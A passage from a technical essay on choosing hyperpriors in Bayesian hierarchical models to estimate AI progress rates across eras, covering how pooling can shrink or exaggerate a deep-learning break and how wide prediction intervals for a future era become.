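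This second argument doesn't extend to two or three AI eras. Gelman notes that with one or two means, no method beats the unpooled estimates for every possible set of true values. Polson and Scott pool toward a fixed point, but a forecaster has to pool toward an average estimated from the same eras, which raises the minimum from three means to four. With two or three eras, pooling can still improve the estimates if the eras are similar, but assuming they are similar is a judgement about AI history, which the general theorem doesn't support. The argument about τ = 0 does apply with any number of eras.

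Polson and Scott also suggest measuring τ relative to the measurement error. In the running example, each rate has a standard error of 3, so τ gets a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 3, and its posterior median is 3.2. This seems to avoid choosing a scale, but it has the odd effect of making the prior for the retained fraction U-shaped, with about a 20% chance of a value below 0.1 and a 20% chance of one above 0.9. It also makes beliefs about how much eras differ depend on the quality of the benchmarks. If Epoch AI measured the same two eras more precisely, the forecaster would have to start out expecting them to be more alike.

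In a later blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman writes that he and his colleagues had gone from uniform and inverse-gamma priors through the half-Cauchy and other options, and were "now" favouring the unit half-normal (A = 1). He doesn't argue for the change there, but one well-known practical reason is that heavy tails make it harder for sampling software to explore the posterior. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) gives this reason for using half-normal priors in trials with at least 100 sites.

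A unit half-normal makes sense if the forecaster has already rescaled the problem so that a spread of about 1 is plausible. In index points a year, it would be a strong assumption, because it puts 95% of the probability on τ below 1.96. For training compute, measured in doublings a year, it would comfortably cover the observed spread of 0.70. A half-normal with a default scale therefore depends on units, as inverse-gamma(ε, ε) does, but its dependence is visible and the forecaster can correct it.

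*Using Bayesian Sequential Logistic Regression to Model the Organ Transplant Selection Process* (2026) takes a middle course, using a half-t with three degrees of freedom and then refitting the model with a half-Cauchy of the same scale as a check. With two eras, three degrees of freedom are enough to give τ a finite variance.

### Testing the two families against each other

Brehm, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*, compared the inverse-gamma and half-t families by simulation. They generated 100 datasets for each of several true values of τ in three kinds of hierarchical model, fitted each dataset with seven priors from each family, and checked how close the estimates came to the true value. The model that copies the eight-schools data is the most relevant because it has one noisy measurement per group. The table gives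 the average estimate of τ in that model and, in brackets, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value.

| Prior | True τ = 0.4 | True τ = 2 | True τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) | 1.6 (0%) | 1.6 (100%) | 2.4 (20%) |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 2.5 (100%) | 2.7 (100%) | 5.2 (88%) |
| Half-t, ν = 4, A = 1 | 1.0 (100%) | 1.0 (100%) | 1.1 (5%) |
| Half-Cauchy, A = 1.2 × true τ | 1.1 (100%) | 3.1 (100%) | 8.6 (100%) |

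Under both the inverse-gamma(1, 1) and the half-t with a scale of 1, the estimate was nearly the same whether the true spread τ was 0.4 or 2, and it barely changed when τ was 10. Eight noisy measurements were not enough to outweigh either prior. The half-t belongs to the family that Gelman recommends, but at τ = 10 its scale was ten times too small, and it failed as badly as the inverse-gamma.

The half-Cauchy in the last row did much better because Brehm and colleagues set its scale from the true τ, which no real analyst knows. To test the effect of a wrong guess, they also compared half-t and inverse-gamma priors with the same degrees of freedom and the same scale, set 1.5 times too large or too small. With a true τ of 10 and ν = 4, the average estimate when the scale was too large was 14.3 under the inverse-gamma and 9.1 under the half-t. When the scale was too small, it was 8.1 under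 the inverse-gamma and 6.6 under the half-t.

The half-t tended to be less biased in most settings, and overstating the scale did less harm, but its intervals were usually wider and the sampling software had more trouble when τ was very small. Brehm and colleagues conclude that the most important step is to choose a reasonable scale from prior knowledge of how large τ is likely to be. Their eight-schools simulations fix the overall mean at its true value. A forecaster with two AI eras has a quarter as many groups and must estimate the mean as well, so the prior should matter even more.

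### Matching an inverse-gamma prior to a plausible variance

Liu defends the inverse-gamma family while rejecting its usual defaults. The proposal is to start with a plausible value m for the variance and choose the prior whose most likely value is m. An inverse-gamma(a, b) density for τ² peaks at b/(a + 1), so the analyst sets

b = m(a + 1)

and uses a to express confidence, with larger values giving a narrower prior. For analysts who want only gentle guidance, Liu suggests values of a between 2 and 5.

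Liu tested the method on simulated students grouped into 10, 30 or 100 schools, centring the matched priors on the true variances. On the original scale, where the variances were near 1, the matched priors did no better than inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01), which happened to work well for variances of that size. Liu then multiplied the variables by 100. With few schools, inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01) underestimated the variance by nearly 19%, while the matched prior stayed centred on the true value. This check used only 20 simulated datasets, but it clearly shows that how well inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01) works depends on the units of measurement.

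The other test used eighth-grade science scores from an international study. Liu estimated the variance between schools from all 273 US schools and used it to set the prior for a subsample of 30 schools with five students each. The 95% interval for the variance was 360 units wide with a flat prior and about 140 with the matched prior. An inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01) prior gave an estimate close to zero. The matched prior did help, but it was bound to fit well because it came from the same schools as the subsample.

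Matching resolves the complaints about ε and about units, because the analyst names a variance in the units of the problem and b changes with those units. It also resolves the complaint that inverse-gamma priors are secretly informative, since a matched prior is openly informative. But it doesn't resolve Polson and Scott's objection. Suppose a forecaster thinks that τ is about 5 points a year, so that m = 25, and chooses a = 3 and therefore b = 100. The prior then puts about 90% of its probability on τ between 4 and 11, and only about 0.1% below 3. This nearly rules out strong pooling, even though the likelihood at τ = 0 in the running example is 0.53 of its peak. Between 4 and 11 the likelihood is at least 0.72 of its peak, so the posterior will look much like the prior.

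That may be acceptable to a forecaster who is sure that eras differ. One who is unsure, and only wants to say that 5 is a reasonable guess, would do better with a half-t prior of similar scale. Liu's simulations don't show how well the method would work with AI eras, because the smallest has ten groups and the priors are centred on the right answer. Liu acknowledges that a misplaced prior would bias the estimates, and data from two eras would do little to correct them.

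### Family or scale

For the priors still in contention, Röver and colleagues find that the family usually matters less than the scale. In their sensitivity analyses, changing a prior's shape while keeping its median fixed had little effect compared with changing its scale. In their experience, the range of τ that holds most of the prior probability matters most. They describe this as a pattern in their examples that needs more investigation.

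The running example follows the same pattern. The table below gives the posterior median of τ in points a year and, in brackets, the value that τ has a 5% chance of exceeding. The three priors in each row have the same median. A median of 5 requires a scale of 7.4 for the half-normal, 6.75 for the half-t and 5 for the half-Cauchy.

| Prior median of τ | Half-normal | Half-t, ν = 4 | Half-Cauchy |
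|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 (3) | 1.2 (4) | 1.3 (9) |
| 5 | 5.1 (13) | 5.0 (15) | 4.4 (20) |
| 20 | 11 (43) | 11 (45) | 9.3 (48) |

Switching family within a row changes the posterior median by less than a fifth, while moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies it by seven or more. The choice of scale therefore matters more than the choice between families such as the half-normal and the half-Cauchy. When the prior median is 1 or 5, the posterior median stays close to it, which is a sign of weak identification.

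The family has more influence on the upper tail, especially when the scale is small. With a prior median of 1, the half-normal leaves a 5% chance that τ exceeds 3, while the half-Cauchy leaves a 5% chance that it exceeds 9. The half-Cauchy therefore offers some protection if the chosen scale is too small, whereas under the half-normal the scale limits τ fairly firmly.

Analysts disagree about which prior suits scarce data. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness*, the study with at least 100 sites, describes the half-Cauchy as a common choice when the data carry little information about τ, because its tail admits large values. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which deals with subgroups of patients in clinical trials, suggests that a somewhat more informative prior might be desirable, because a handful of subgroups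 usually provides too little information to estimate τ. For two AI eras, a heavy tail is a sensible precaution if the forecaster has little confidence in the scale. But it also gives probability to enormous spreads that general knowledge rules out, so a forecaster who can defend a ceiling for τ should use a lighter tail.

Either way, the forecaster can judge a scale by working out how much it implies two eras will differ. Most people will find that easier to assess than the standard deviation of a hypothetical population of eras. For the half-normal, *Unified implementation* gives a 90% prior probability that two groups differ by between 0.02 and 3.09 times the scale. A scale of 5 therefore means that two eras will probably differ by between 0.1 and 15 points a year. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) recommends that researchers do something similar and ask how much two comparable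 studies could differ at most.

*A Flat Connection* (2026), a paper on computation in hierarchical models, recommends refitting the model with a different hyperprior to see how much the estimates depend on it. With two eras, the estimates will almost certainly change when the hyperprior's scale changes, so a refit that changes only its family can give false reassurance.

Röver and colleagues reanalyse the two liver-transplant trials, whose corrected 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0 to 129. With a half-normal prior of scale 0.5 on the spread between trials, the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.5, which supports a substantial benefit. The posterior for the spread is almost identical to the prior, since the two trials were compatible with any spread from zero to 10 or 20 on the logarithmic scale. The interval became usable because the analysts judged that a spread above 1 would be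 extreme.

They could defend that view with evidence from many earlier meta-analyses. Röver argues more generally that analysts with different priors are in effect answering different questions, so their results naturally differ. The same is true of two forecasters who choose scales of 1 and 20 for the spread between AI eras. The two measured rates can't show which forecaster is right, and neither forecaster has earlier AI histories to consult.

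## How pooling can erase a deep-learning break

A hierarchical model of two eras implicitly sets a prior on the break between them. If both true rates come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, their difference comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation √2 × τ. A forecaster who sets τ to 1 point a year therefore assumes that about two-thirds of breaks are smaller than 1.4 points a year. On that assumption, a measured break of 8 points a year looks mostly like measurement error.

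Röver and Friede (2018), in *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation*, prove that the two descriptions give identical estimates when there are two groups and μ has a flat prior. This partly answers the objection that a population of AI eras is a fiction, because the forecaster only needs a view on how far the second era's rate is likely to lie from the first. With three or more eras, the equivalence no longer holds in this simple form.

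### The retained fraction

Let δ be the true break, the current era's rate minus the older era's. Before seeing the data, δ has a mean of zero and a variance of 2τ². The measured difference d equals δ plus an error with variance s₁² + s₂². The best estimate of δ is an average of zero and d, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the weight on d is

B = 2τ² / (2τ² + s₁² + s₂²)

This extends the retained fraction to eras with unequal standard errors. When both errors equal s, the fraction is again τ²/(τ² + s²). In the running example, setting τ to 1, 3 or 10 points a year keeps 0.8, 4.0 or 7.3 of the 8 measured points.

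A small τ also makes the forecaster confident that the break is small. At τ = 1, the 95% interval for the true break runs from −1.8 to 3.4 points a year, while the two measurements alone give −0.3 to 16.3. The narrower interval excludes the measured break of 8, and almost all of its precision comes from the assumption about τ.

### Which era moves

The retained fraction depends only on the sum of the two squared errors, but the less precise estimate moves further. By a formula in *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* (Röver and Friede, 2020), the current era's estimate moves toward the older era's measured rate by a share s₂²/(2τ² + s₁² + s₂²) of the difference. For the older era's share, the numerator is s₁².

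The table below splits the same total error between the eras in three ways. The squared errors always add up to 18, so whichever era is noisier, the break left after pooling is 4.0 points at τ = 3 and 0.8 points under a half-normal hyperprior with a scale of 1.

| Standard error, older era | Standard error, current era | Older rate at τ = 3 | Current rate at τ = 3 | Current rate under half-normal(1) |
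|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| 4.1 | 1 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 |

The middle row is the dangerous case for a forecast of current progress, because pooling lowers the current era's estimate from the measured 14 points a year to 7.2, close to the older era's 6. In the bottom row the break shrinks just as much, but nearly all of the change is to the older era's estimate, so a forecast based on today's rate would barely change.

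Estimates of a new era's growth rate tend to be noisy because the era is short. For n evenly spaced measurements over T years, with a typical scatter of σ around the trend line, the standard error of the slope is roughly σ√12/(T√n). If measurements arrive at a steady pace, n grows in proportion to T, and the standard error falls as T^(−3/2). An era a quarter as long then has a standard error eight times as large. For example, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period after February 2022 alone, it estimated a factor of 4.4 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. In doublings a year, the second interval is more than nine times as wide as the first.

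The straight-line fits to the Epoch Capabilities Index are one exception. They gave a smaller standard error for reasoning models than for the earlier non-reasoning models, because the reasoning models' scores lie closer to a line.

Medical statisticians face the same situation when they combine a small trial with a larger body of weaker evidence. Röver and Friede combine a 12-patient trial of doxycycline in Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disease, with an observational study of 88 patients. On a logarithmic scale where negative numbers mean fewer deaths, the trial's estimate was −0.17 with a standard error of 0.63, and the observational study's was −0.50 with a standard error of 0.25. Pooling them with a half-normal hyperprior of scale 0.5 moved the trial's estimate to −0.37, so the trial's own result carried about 40% of the weight. Doubling the scale raised that weight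 to 53%.

In return, the trial's interval became a third narrower under the smaller scale, which Röver and Friede equate to raising the number of patients from 12 to about 27. They also show that a group's own data always keep some minimum weight, which analysts can calculate in advance from the standard errors, so they consider fears that outside data will overwhelm a small study largely unwarranted.

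That is less reassuring for AI eras. The minimum that holds under every hyperprior is the weight at τ = 0, which for the current era is s₁²/(s₁² + s₂²). It is one half when the eras have equal errors, but only 6% in the middle row of the table. A higher minimum requires a hyperprior that gives little probability to small values of τ. In the doxycycline trial, the analysts had evidence about typical spreads between studies to help them choose a hyperprior.

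### How much of the break survives

Since the forecaster doesn't know τ, the estimate of the break is the measured difference multiplied by the average retained fraction over the posterior for τ:

surviving break = d × ∫ B(τ) p(τ) L(τ) dτ / ∫ p(τ) L(τ) dτ

Here p is the hyperprior and L is the marginal likelihood. The table gives numerical integration results for six hyperpriors, assuming measured rates of 6 and 14, normal errors of known and equal size, and a flat prior on μ. The inverse-gamma priors apply to τ² and the others to τ. The first column of results is for the running example, and the other two use smaller errors.

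| Hyperprior | Points left of 8, standard error 3 | Standard error 1 | Standard error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) | 2.0 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 3.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

With a standard error of 3, the break that survives pooling ranges from a tenth to nearly nine-tenths of the measured difference, depending on the hyperprior, though all of these hyperpriors are standard choices or close to it. The estimate for the current era is the average of 10 plus half the surviving break, which gives 10.4 points a year in the first row and 13.5 in the last. After five years, the two forecasts differ by almost 16 index points.

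The calculation averages the retained fraction over the posterior for τ instead of inserting a single typical value of τ into the formula. Under the half-Cauchy with scale 5, the correct figure is 4.9 points of the break retained. Inserting the posterior mean of τ would give 6.8, and inserting the posterior median would give 5.5. Both are too high because the posterior also gives weight to small values of τ, at which very little of the break survives.

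The 3.4 points that remain under inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) are an average that falls between two very different accounts of AI history. About 29% of the posterior lies below τ = 0.5, where less than a quarter of a point remains, and about 44% lies above τ = 3, where more than half of the break does. Smaller parameters push the posterior for τ toward zero, which also shrinks the break. With both parameters at 0.01, 3.9 points remain, compared with 2.5 at one millionth and 1.9 at one billionth.

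### When the measured break is larger

One might hope that a bigger break would overcome a sceptical hyperprior. A larger difference does shift the posterior toward larger values of τ, which statisticians call dynamic borrowing: the further apart two groups are, the less each one influences the other. How strongly this happens depends on the tail of the hyperprior. These are the average retained fractions when each era has a standard error of 3:

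| Hyperprior | Measured difference near 0 | Difference of 8 | Difference of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The first column gives the lowest fraction of a break that each hyperprior can retain, whatever the two measured rates, so a forecaster can calculate it before collecting data. Under the half-normal with a scale of 1, an 8-point break raises the fraction only from 0.08 to 0.10, so the data barely affect the amount of pooling. Even a 20-point break, nearly five standard errors from zero, shrinks by 70%. The half-Cauchy with the same scale shrinks an 8-point break heavily but keeps most of a 20-point one.

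Discounting a measured difference is sometimes right. A forecaster convinced that eras rarely differ by more than 3 points a year should suspect that a noisy 8-point difference is mostly error. If that conviction is correct, pooling gives more accurate estimates on average than the raw measurements. Röver and Friede simulated pooling a small study (standard error 0.8) with a large one (standard error 0.2), using a half-normal hyperprior of scale 0.5 for the spread. When they drew the true spread from that hyperprior, so that the assumption was correct, 95% intervals for the small study contained the true value 94.7% of the time. When the true spread was 2, four times the scale, that figure fell to 79%. With a hyperprior of scale 1 and the same true spread, it was 90.5%.

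### Better measurement makes the hyperprior matter less

The results under the six hyperpriors converge quickly as the standard error shrinks, as the last two columns of the table of surviving breaks show. With a standard error of 1, the hyperpriors leave between 6.4 and 7.9 points of the break. With a standard error of 0.5, all of them leave more than 7.5, including the half-normal with a scale of 1, which erases nine-tenths of the break at a standard error of 3. Most of the change under that hyperprior comes between standard errors of 3 and 1, and at 2 it still leaves only 2.1 points.

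As the measurement errors shrink, pooling erases less of the break for two reasons. For a given τ, the retained fraction rises because s² is smaller. The likelihood near τ = 0 also drops sharply, because measurement error can no longer explain the difference between the eras, so small values of τ get little posterior weight. The hyperprior therefore determines the estimated size of a past break only when the era rates are measured poorly relative to the difference between them. Precise rates still leave τ uncertain, but the retained fraction is close to one for any τ above a certain point.

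Researchers can measure training compute well both before and after the start of deep learning. Sevilla and colleagues call compute the "most readily quantified factor" in AI progress. The unit, an arithmetic operation, was the same in 1952 as in 2022, and researchers can often estimate the number of operations from a published description of the system or from how long its hardware ran. These estimates are rough, so Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each one by a random factor between one half and two when they calculated their intervals. But compute grew by about ten orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2010, so errors of a factor of two in individual systems hardly change the slope.

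Their fit to all 98 systems from 2010 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. The earlier era's doubling time was 21.3 months, so the break is about 1.6 doublings a year. The standard errors on the rates are roughly 0.08 for the earlier era and 0.12 for the later one. With a half-normal hyperprior on τ with a scale of 1 doubling a year, pooling keeps 99% of the break. It still keeps 95% with a scale of 0.2, which puts 95% of the prior probability on τ below 0.4.

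Sevilla and colleagues' narrower selection of 72 systems gives a much wider interval, 4.3 to 9.0 months. With that interval, 90% of the break remains under one hyperprior and 61% under the other. The break is almost the same size in both selections, so the results differ mostly because the newer rate is less precise in the narrower one. Sevilla and colleagues also warn that their selection of milestone systems is biased in several ways, which the intervals don't cover. That bias would have to account for a nearly fourfold difference in growth rates to remove the break.

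No unit of capability stays the same for so long. Epoch AI says the core problem is that benchmarks "tend to saturate within 1-3 years", after which they can't distinguish better systems from good ones. A longer series has to link each benchmark to the next through systems tested on both, and each link adds error. Most of these links are missing for the decades before 2012. A checkers program from the 1950s, a medical expert system from the 1970s and a speech recogniser from the 1990s did different jobs, and no common test would rank them.

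Any capability rate for that older period would be very imprecise, so the hyperprior would largely determine the estimated size of a deep-learning break in capability, even though it barely affects the break in compute. Suppose the older era's rate has a standard error of 6 and the current rate has a standard error of 1. At τ = 3, pooling removes about two-thirds of the measured break, almost entirely by moving the older era's less precise estimate. The current rate moves by only 2% of the measured difference. The forecaster keeps a good estimate of the present pace but loses a good estimate of how much deep learning changed it, which matters for judging how large the next break could be.

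### When the estimate of τ is zero

Many analysts avoid the choice of hyperprior by estimating τ from the data and then treating the estimate as exact. With two eras, the usual estimate is the peak of the marginal likelihood. Substituting its formula into the retained fraction gives a simple rule:

surviving break = d − (s₁² + s₂²)/d if d² > s₁² + s₂², and zero otherwise

Here d is positive. In the running example, the rule leaves a break of 8 − 18/8 = 5.75 points, more than either half-normal hyperprior in the table leaves. But the remaining break falls steeply as the measured difference shrinks. If the current era's measured rate were 11 points a year instead of 14, the remaining break would be 1.4 points, and at 10 it would be zero.

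In the last case the analysis would give both eras a rate of 8 points a year, with a standard error of 2.1. It would put the break at exactly zero, with no uncertainty, because setting τ = 0 assumes that the two eras have the same rate. A half-normal hyperprior with a scale of 5 would keep about 1.8 points of the measured 4-point break and leave the forecaster unsure about the rest. Röver and Friede point out that falling back on a spread of zero is the least cautious analysis.

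How often this happens follows from the normal distribution. If the true τ is zero, d has a standard deviation of √(s₁² + s₂²), and it falls within one standard deviation of zero 68% of the time. An estimate of zero would then be correct. For any true τ and two equally precise eras, the probability is

P(estimate is zero) = 2Φ(√(1 − B)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the retained fraction at the true τ. If half of the measured difference ought to survive, the estimate erases all of it in 52% of cases. If nine-tenths ought to survive, it still does so in 25%.

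Friede and colleagues found the 29% of zero estimates for a large true spread in a wider set of simulations, with 15,000 pairs of trials for each combination of sample size and spread. They measured treatment effects as log odds ratios, and they call a spread of 0.5 on that scale substantial and 1.0 large. The table gives the percentage of pairs with an estimated spread of zero when both trials have the same number of patients.

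| Patients in each trial | True τ = 0 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68 | 62 | 47 | 29 |
| 100 | 68 | 52 | 29 | 15 |
| 400 | 68 | 34 | 16 | 8 |

With 25 patients, each trial has a standard error of 0.4. If we rescale the trials to AI eras with standard errors of 3 points a year, the true spreads of 0.5 and 1.0 become τ of 3.75 and 7.5 points a year. A forecaster who knew τ would keep 61% of a measured break at the smaller spread and 86% at the larger. A forecaster who relied on the usual estimate of τ would keep none of the break in 47% of cases at the smaller spread and 29% at the larger.

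The table also shows that larger trials help a lot, just as measuring each era more precisely would. More groups also help. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, simulated sets of 3, 5 and 10 trials and found that estimates of zero were frequent with few trials and rarer with more. When eras are measured equally precisely and half of the measured differences between them should survive pooling, the chance of a zero estimate is 52% with two eras, 39% with three, 26% with five and 12% with ten.

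Switching to another standard estimator gives little protection. Friede and colleagues compared three that can equal zero and found that they did so in similar proportions of cases. They also found that errors in the estimated average treatment effect differed by less than 9% between estimators. Medical researchers often want only that average, so the problem may seem minor to them. But forecasters usually want the rate of a particular era, which depends much more on τ.

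### Priors that keep the estimate off zero

When a spread of zero is implausible to begin with, Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, propose multiplying the likelihood by a gamma density for τ before maximizing it. With a shape parameter of 2, the density is proportional to τ · exp(−λτ). It equals zero at τ = 0, so the maximum can't be there. Their default lets λ approach zero, which leaves a factor of τ.

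The factor rises linearly from zero, so unlike an inverse-gamma prior, it still allows estimates fairly close to zero if the data favour them. When the unpenalised estimate is zero, Chung and colleagues' default gives an estimate about one standard error above zero, which the data can't rule out. As the number of groups grows, the penalty stops mattering.

With only two eras, the default runs into trouble. Multiplying the marginal likelihood by τ gives

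τ · (τ² + s²)^(−1/2) · exp(−d² / [4(τ² + s²)])

for equally precise eras. This expression keeps rising as τ grows, so it has no peak, and the estimate runs off to infinity. The forecaster has escaped complete pooling only to end up with no pooling. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which sets μ to its best-fitting value instead of averaging over it, does give a finite answer with the same penalty. In the running example τ comes to 5.9, and 6.3 points of the break survive. If the two measured rates had been identical, τ would have been 3.

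To get a finite estimate from the marginal likelihood, the forecaster has to choose a positive λ, which sets the mean of the gamma prior to 2/λ. A prior mean of 2 points a year leaves 1.3 points of the break, and a prior mean of 20 leaves 6.7. Avoiding zero therefore still requires the forecaster to choose a scale, as with a half-normal or a half-Cauchy. A single estimate also leaves out the uncertainty in τ, which averaging over the posterior would include. Chung and colleagues report that their default approximates the posterior median under a noninformative prior, but with two eras a flat prior on τ has no proper posterior, so there is no median to approximate.

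In a 2026 blog post, *Pinning the group-level variance parameters to speed computation for hierarchical models*, Gelman, who worked on that method with Chung, says he often recommends a blunter alternative, which is to fix the spread at a value chosen from knowledge of the subject. In his experience, the results are often not very sensitive to this value, provided that it isn't so small that the group estimates lose their differences or so large that they become very noisy. His advice concerns big hierarchical models and doesn't apply to two poorly measured eras, where raising τ from 1 to 10 increases the surviving break from 0.8 to 7.3 points.

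Gelman also suggests, but has not tested, drawing ten values of the spread from a prior, fitting the model with each, and combining the fits by stacking. Stacking gives more weight to the fits that better predict data left out of the fit. With two eras, leaving one out means predicting its rate from only the other.

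## How a wide variance exaggerates past and future breaks

A forecaster who worries about erasing a real break may choose a hyperprior that favours large values of τ. Pooling then changes little, and the estimated break keeps most of its measurement error. The problem is worse for an era that hasn't started yet, because the uncertainty about its rate keeps growing as τ grows.

### Selecting breaks by size

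Suppose the true rates of two eras differ by 2 points a year and each measured rate has a standard error of 3. The measured difference then has a standard error of 4.2, so it has to reach about 8.5 points, more than four times the true difference, to pass a test of two standard errors. About 7% of measurements would pass. Those that did would average 10.3 points in size, and about one in ten would make the slower era look faster.

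Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove that it gets worse as the true effect shrinks relative to its standard error. It is therefore worst in studies with low power, meaning a low chance of a significant result. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), significant estimates are about 2.9 times too large on average when power is 13%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example with 6% power, where significant estimates were 9.7 times too large and 24% had the wrong sign. The two eras fall between these cases, with significant differences about five times too large. Among the differences that pass the test, the usual 95% confidence interval would contain the true difference of 2 points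 only about 55% of the time.

Forecasters select AI eras in a similar way, because they draw the line between eras where the pace seemed to change. Searching for the break date after seeing the data strengthens this selection effect.

Pooling can correct for this. Van Zwet and Cator show that if true effects come from a normal distribution centred on zero with a known spread, pooled estimates of large measured effects are right on average. But the correction works only if the spread used is about right. For a measured difference of 8.5 points, a uniform hyperprior from 0 to 100 gives a pooled estimate of 7.6 points, nearly four times the true difference of 2. A half-normal hyperprior with a scale of 5 gives 4.9, and one with a scale of 1 gives 0.9, which is too small.

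Selecting a break for its size exaggerates it much only when the measurement is noisy. The measured break in training compute at 2010 is about eleven standard errors from zero, so selection adds almost no exaggeration. In the noisy example, the exaggerated difference also raises the estimate of τ. Two eras that truly differ by 2 points a year have a realised spread of 1.4, but a measured difference of 8.5 puts the peak of the likelihood at τ = 5.2. A forecaster who relies on that peak will expect the next break to be large as well.

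### Predicting the next era

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that medical researchers should predict the effect in a new study instead of reporting only the average. They constructed 80 studies whose results vary widely but have exactly the same average and standard error as eight real trials whose results hardly differ. The average alone would not show a doctor deciding whether to use the treatment somewhere new how much its effect varies.

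For AI, the equivalent is an era that hasn't begun. Its rate, θ_new, comes from N(μ, τ²), and the forecaster knows μ only approximately. If τ were known, the prediction would be

θ_new ~ N(μ̂, τ² + V), where V = 1 / Σ [1/(τ² + s_e²)]

Here μ̂ is the weighted average of the measured rates and V is the variance of the error in that average. In the running example, the total variance is 1.5τ² + 4.5. Raising τ from 3 to 9 points a year widens the 95% prediction interval for the next era from 2 to 18 points a year to −12 to 32. It raises the estimate for the current era only from 12 to 13.6. That estimate can never exceed the measured 14, but the prediction interval widens without limit as τ grows.

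Averaging over the posterior for τ gives these results:

| Hyperprior on τ | Estimate for the current era | 95% prediction interval for the next era |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 10.4 | 5 to 15 |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | 12.2 | −4 to 24 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 5 | 12.4 | −14 to 34 |
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 13.5 | −101 to 121 |

The half-normal and half-Cauchy priors with a scale of 5 give nearly the same estimates for the current era, but the half-Cauchy's interval for the next era is about 70% wider. All four intervals centre on 10, the average of the two eras. Because the model does not use the order of the eras, it predicts that the next one will probably be slower than the current one.

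### When the rates are exact

If the forecaster knew the past rates exactly, the prediction interval would have a simple form:

ȳ ± t × S × √(1 + 1/J)

Here ȳ and S are the mean and sample standard deviation of the J rates, and t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. *Bayesian Tolerance Interval* (2022) takes the underlying distribution from the textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*. The term 1/J allows for error in the average, and t allows for uncertainty about τ. The value of t is 1.96 with many eras, 4.3 with three, and 12.7 with two.

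This formula gives the interval of −78 to 98 points a year for the rates 6 and 14, and an interval of −2.2 to 4.8 doublings a year for the three compute rates of 0.6, 2.0 and 1.2. The index forecast gives a 19% chance that AI capability declines during the next era and a 12% chance that it grows at more than twice the current rate.

The formula corresponds to a prior proportional to 1/τ, which is uniform on μ and on log τ. *BDA lecture 3*, a set of slides on the same textbook, gives the same prior in terms of the variance, as 1/σ². The prior works here because two different exact rates rule out a spread of zero, but with noisy rates its posterior would be improper. A flat prior on τ leaves one fewer degree of freedom, so two eras have none, and the interval for the three compute rates widens to between −13 and 16 doublings a year.

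Part of this result doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If the rates of J past eras and one future era are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, the future rate has a (J − 1)/(J + 1) chance of falling between the lowest and highest past rates. That chance is one in three with two past eras and one in two with three. A forecast that confines the next era to the range already seen is therefore overconfident unless the forecaster has other information.

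*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) finds that when there are few studies, intervals that treat an estimate of τ as exact contain the new effect much less often than they should. In the running example, treating the peak of the likelihood, τ = 4.8, as exact gives a 95% interval of −2 to 22 points a year, which looks much more sensible but is unreliable for this reason. The paper's alternative draws many values of τ² from a distribution that reflects the uncertainty about τ², then draws a new effect for each. In the running example, it gives an interval of −78 to 98, almost the same as the exact rates did, even though each rate has a standard error of 3.

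Noma and Schwarzer tested their method on sets of 4 to 20 studies. Kronthaler and Held (2025) report in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* that a related method's 95% intervals typically reach the right coverage when there are more than three studies, but AI forecasters have only two or three eras.

### Working with the logarithm of the rate

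Modeling the logarithms of the rates rules out negative rates. It also treats a doubling of the pace as equally large whether the pace starts at 1 point a year or 10. The prediction interval for the three compute rates then becomes 0.06 to 23 doublings a year. The lower end is now possible, but at the upper end compute would double every 16 days. For the two index rates, the upper end is about 100,000 points a year.

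The average rate behaves even worse. If log θ_new is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the expected rate is

E[θ_new] = exp(μ + τ²/2)

A forecaster who doesn't know τ has to average this over the posterior for τ. Under a half-Cauchy hyperprior, the posterior density falls only as a power of τ, while exp(τ²/2) grows faster than any power, so the expected rate of the next era is infinite for any half-Cauchy scale and any number of past eras.

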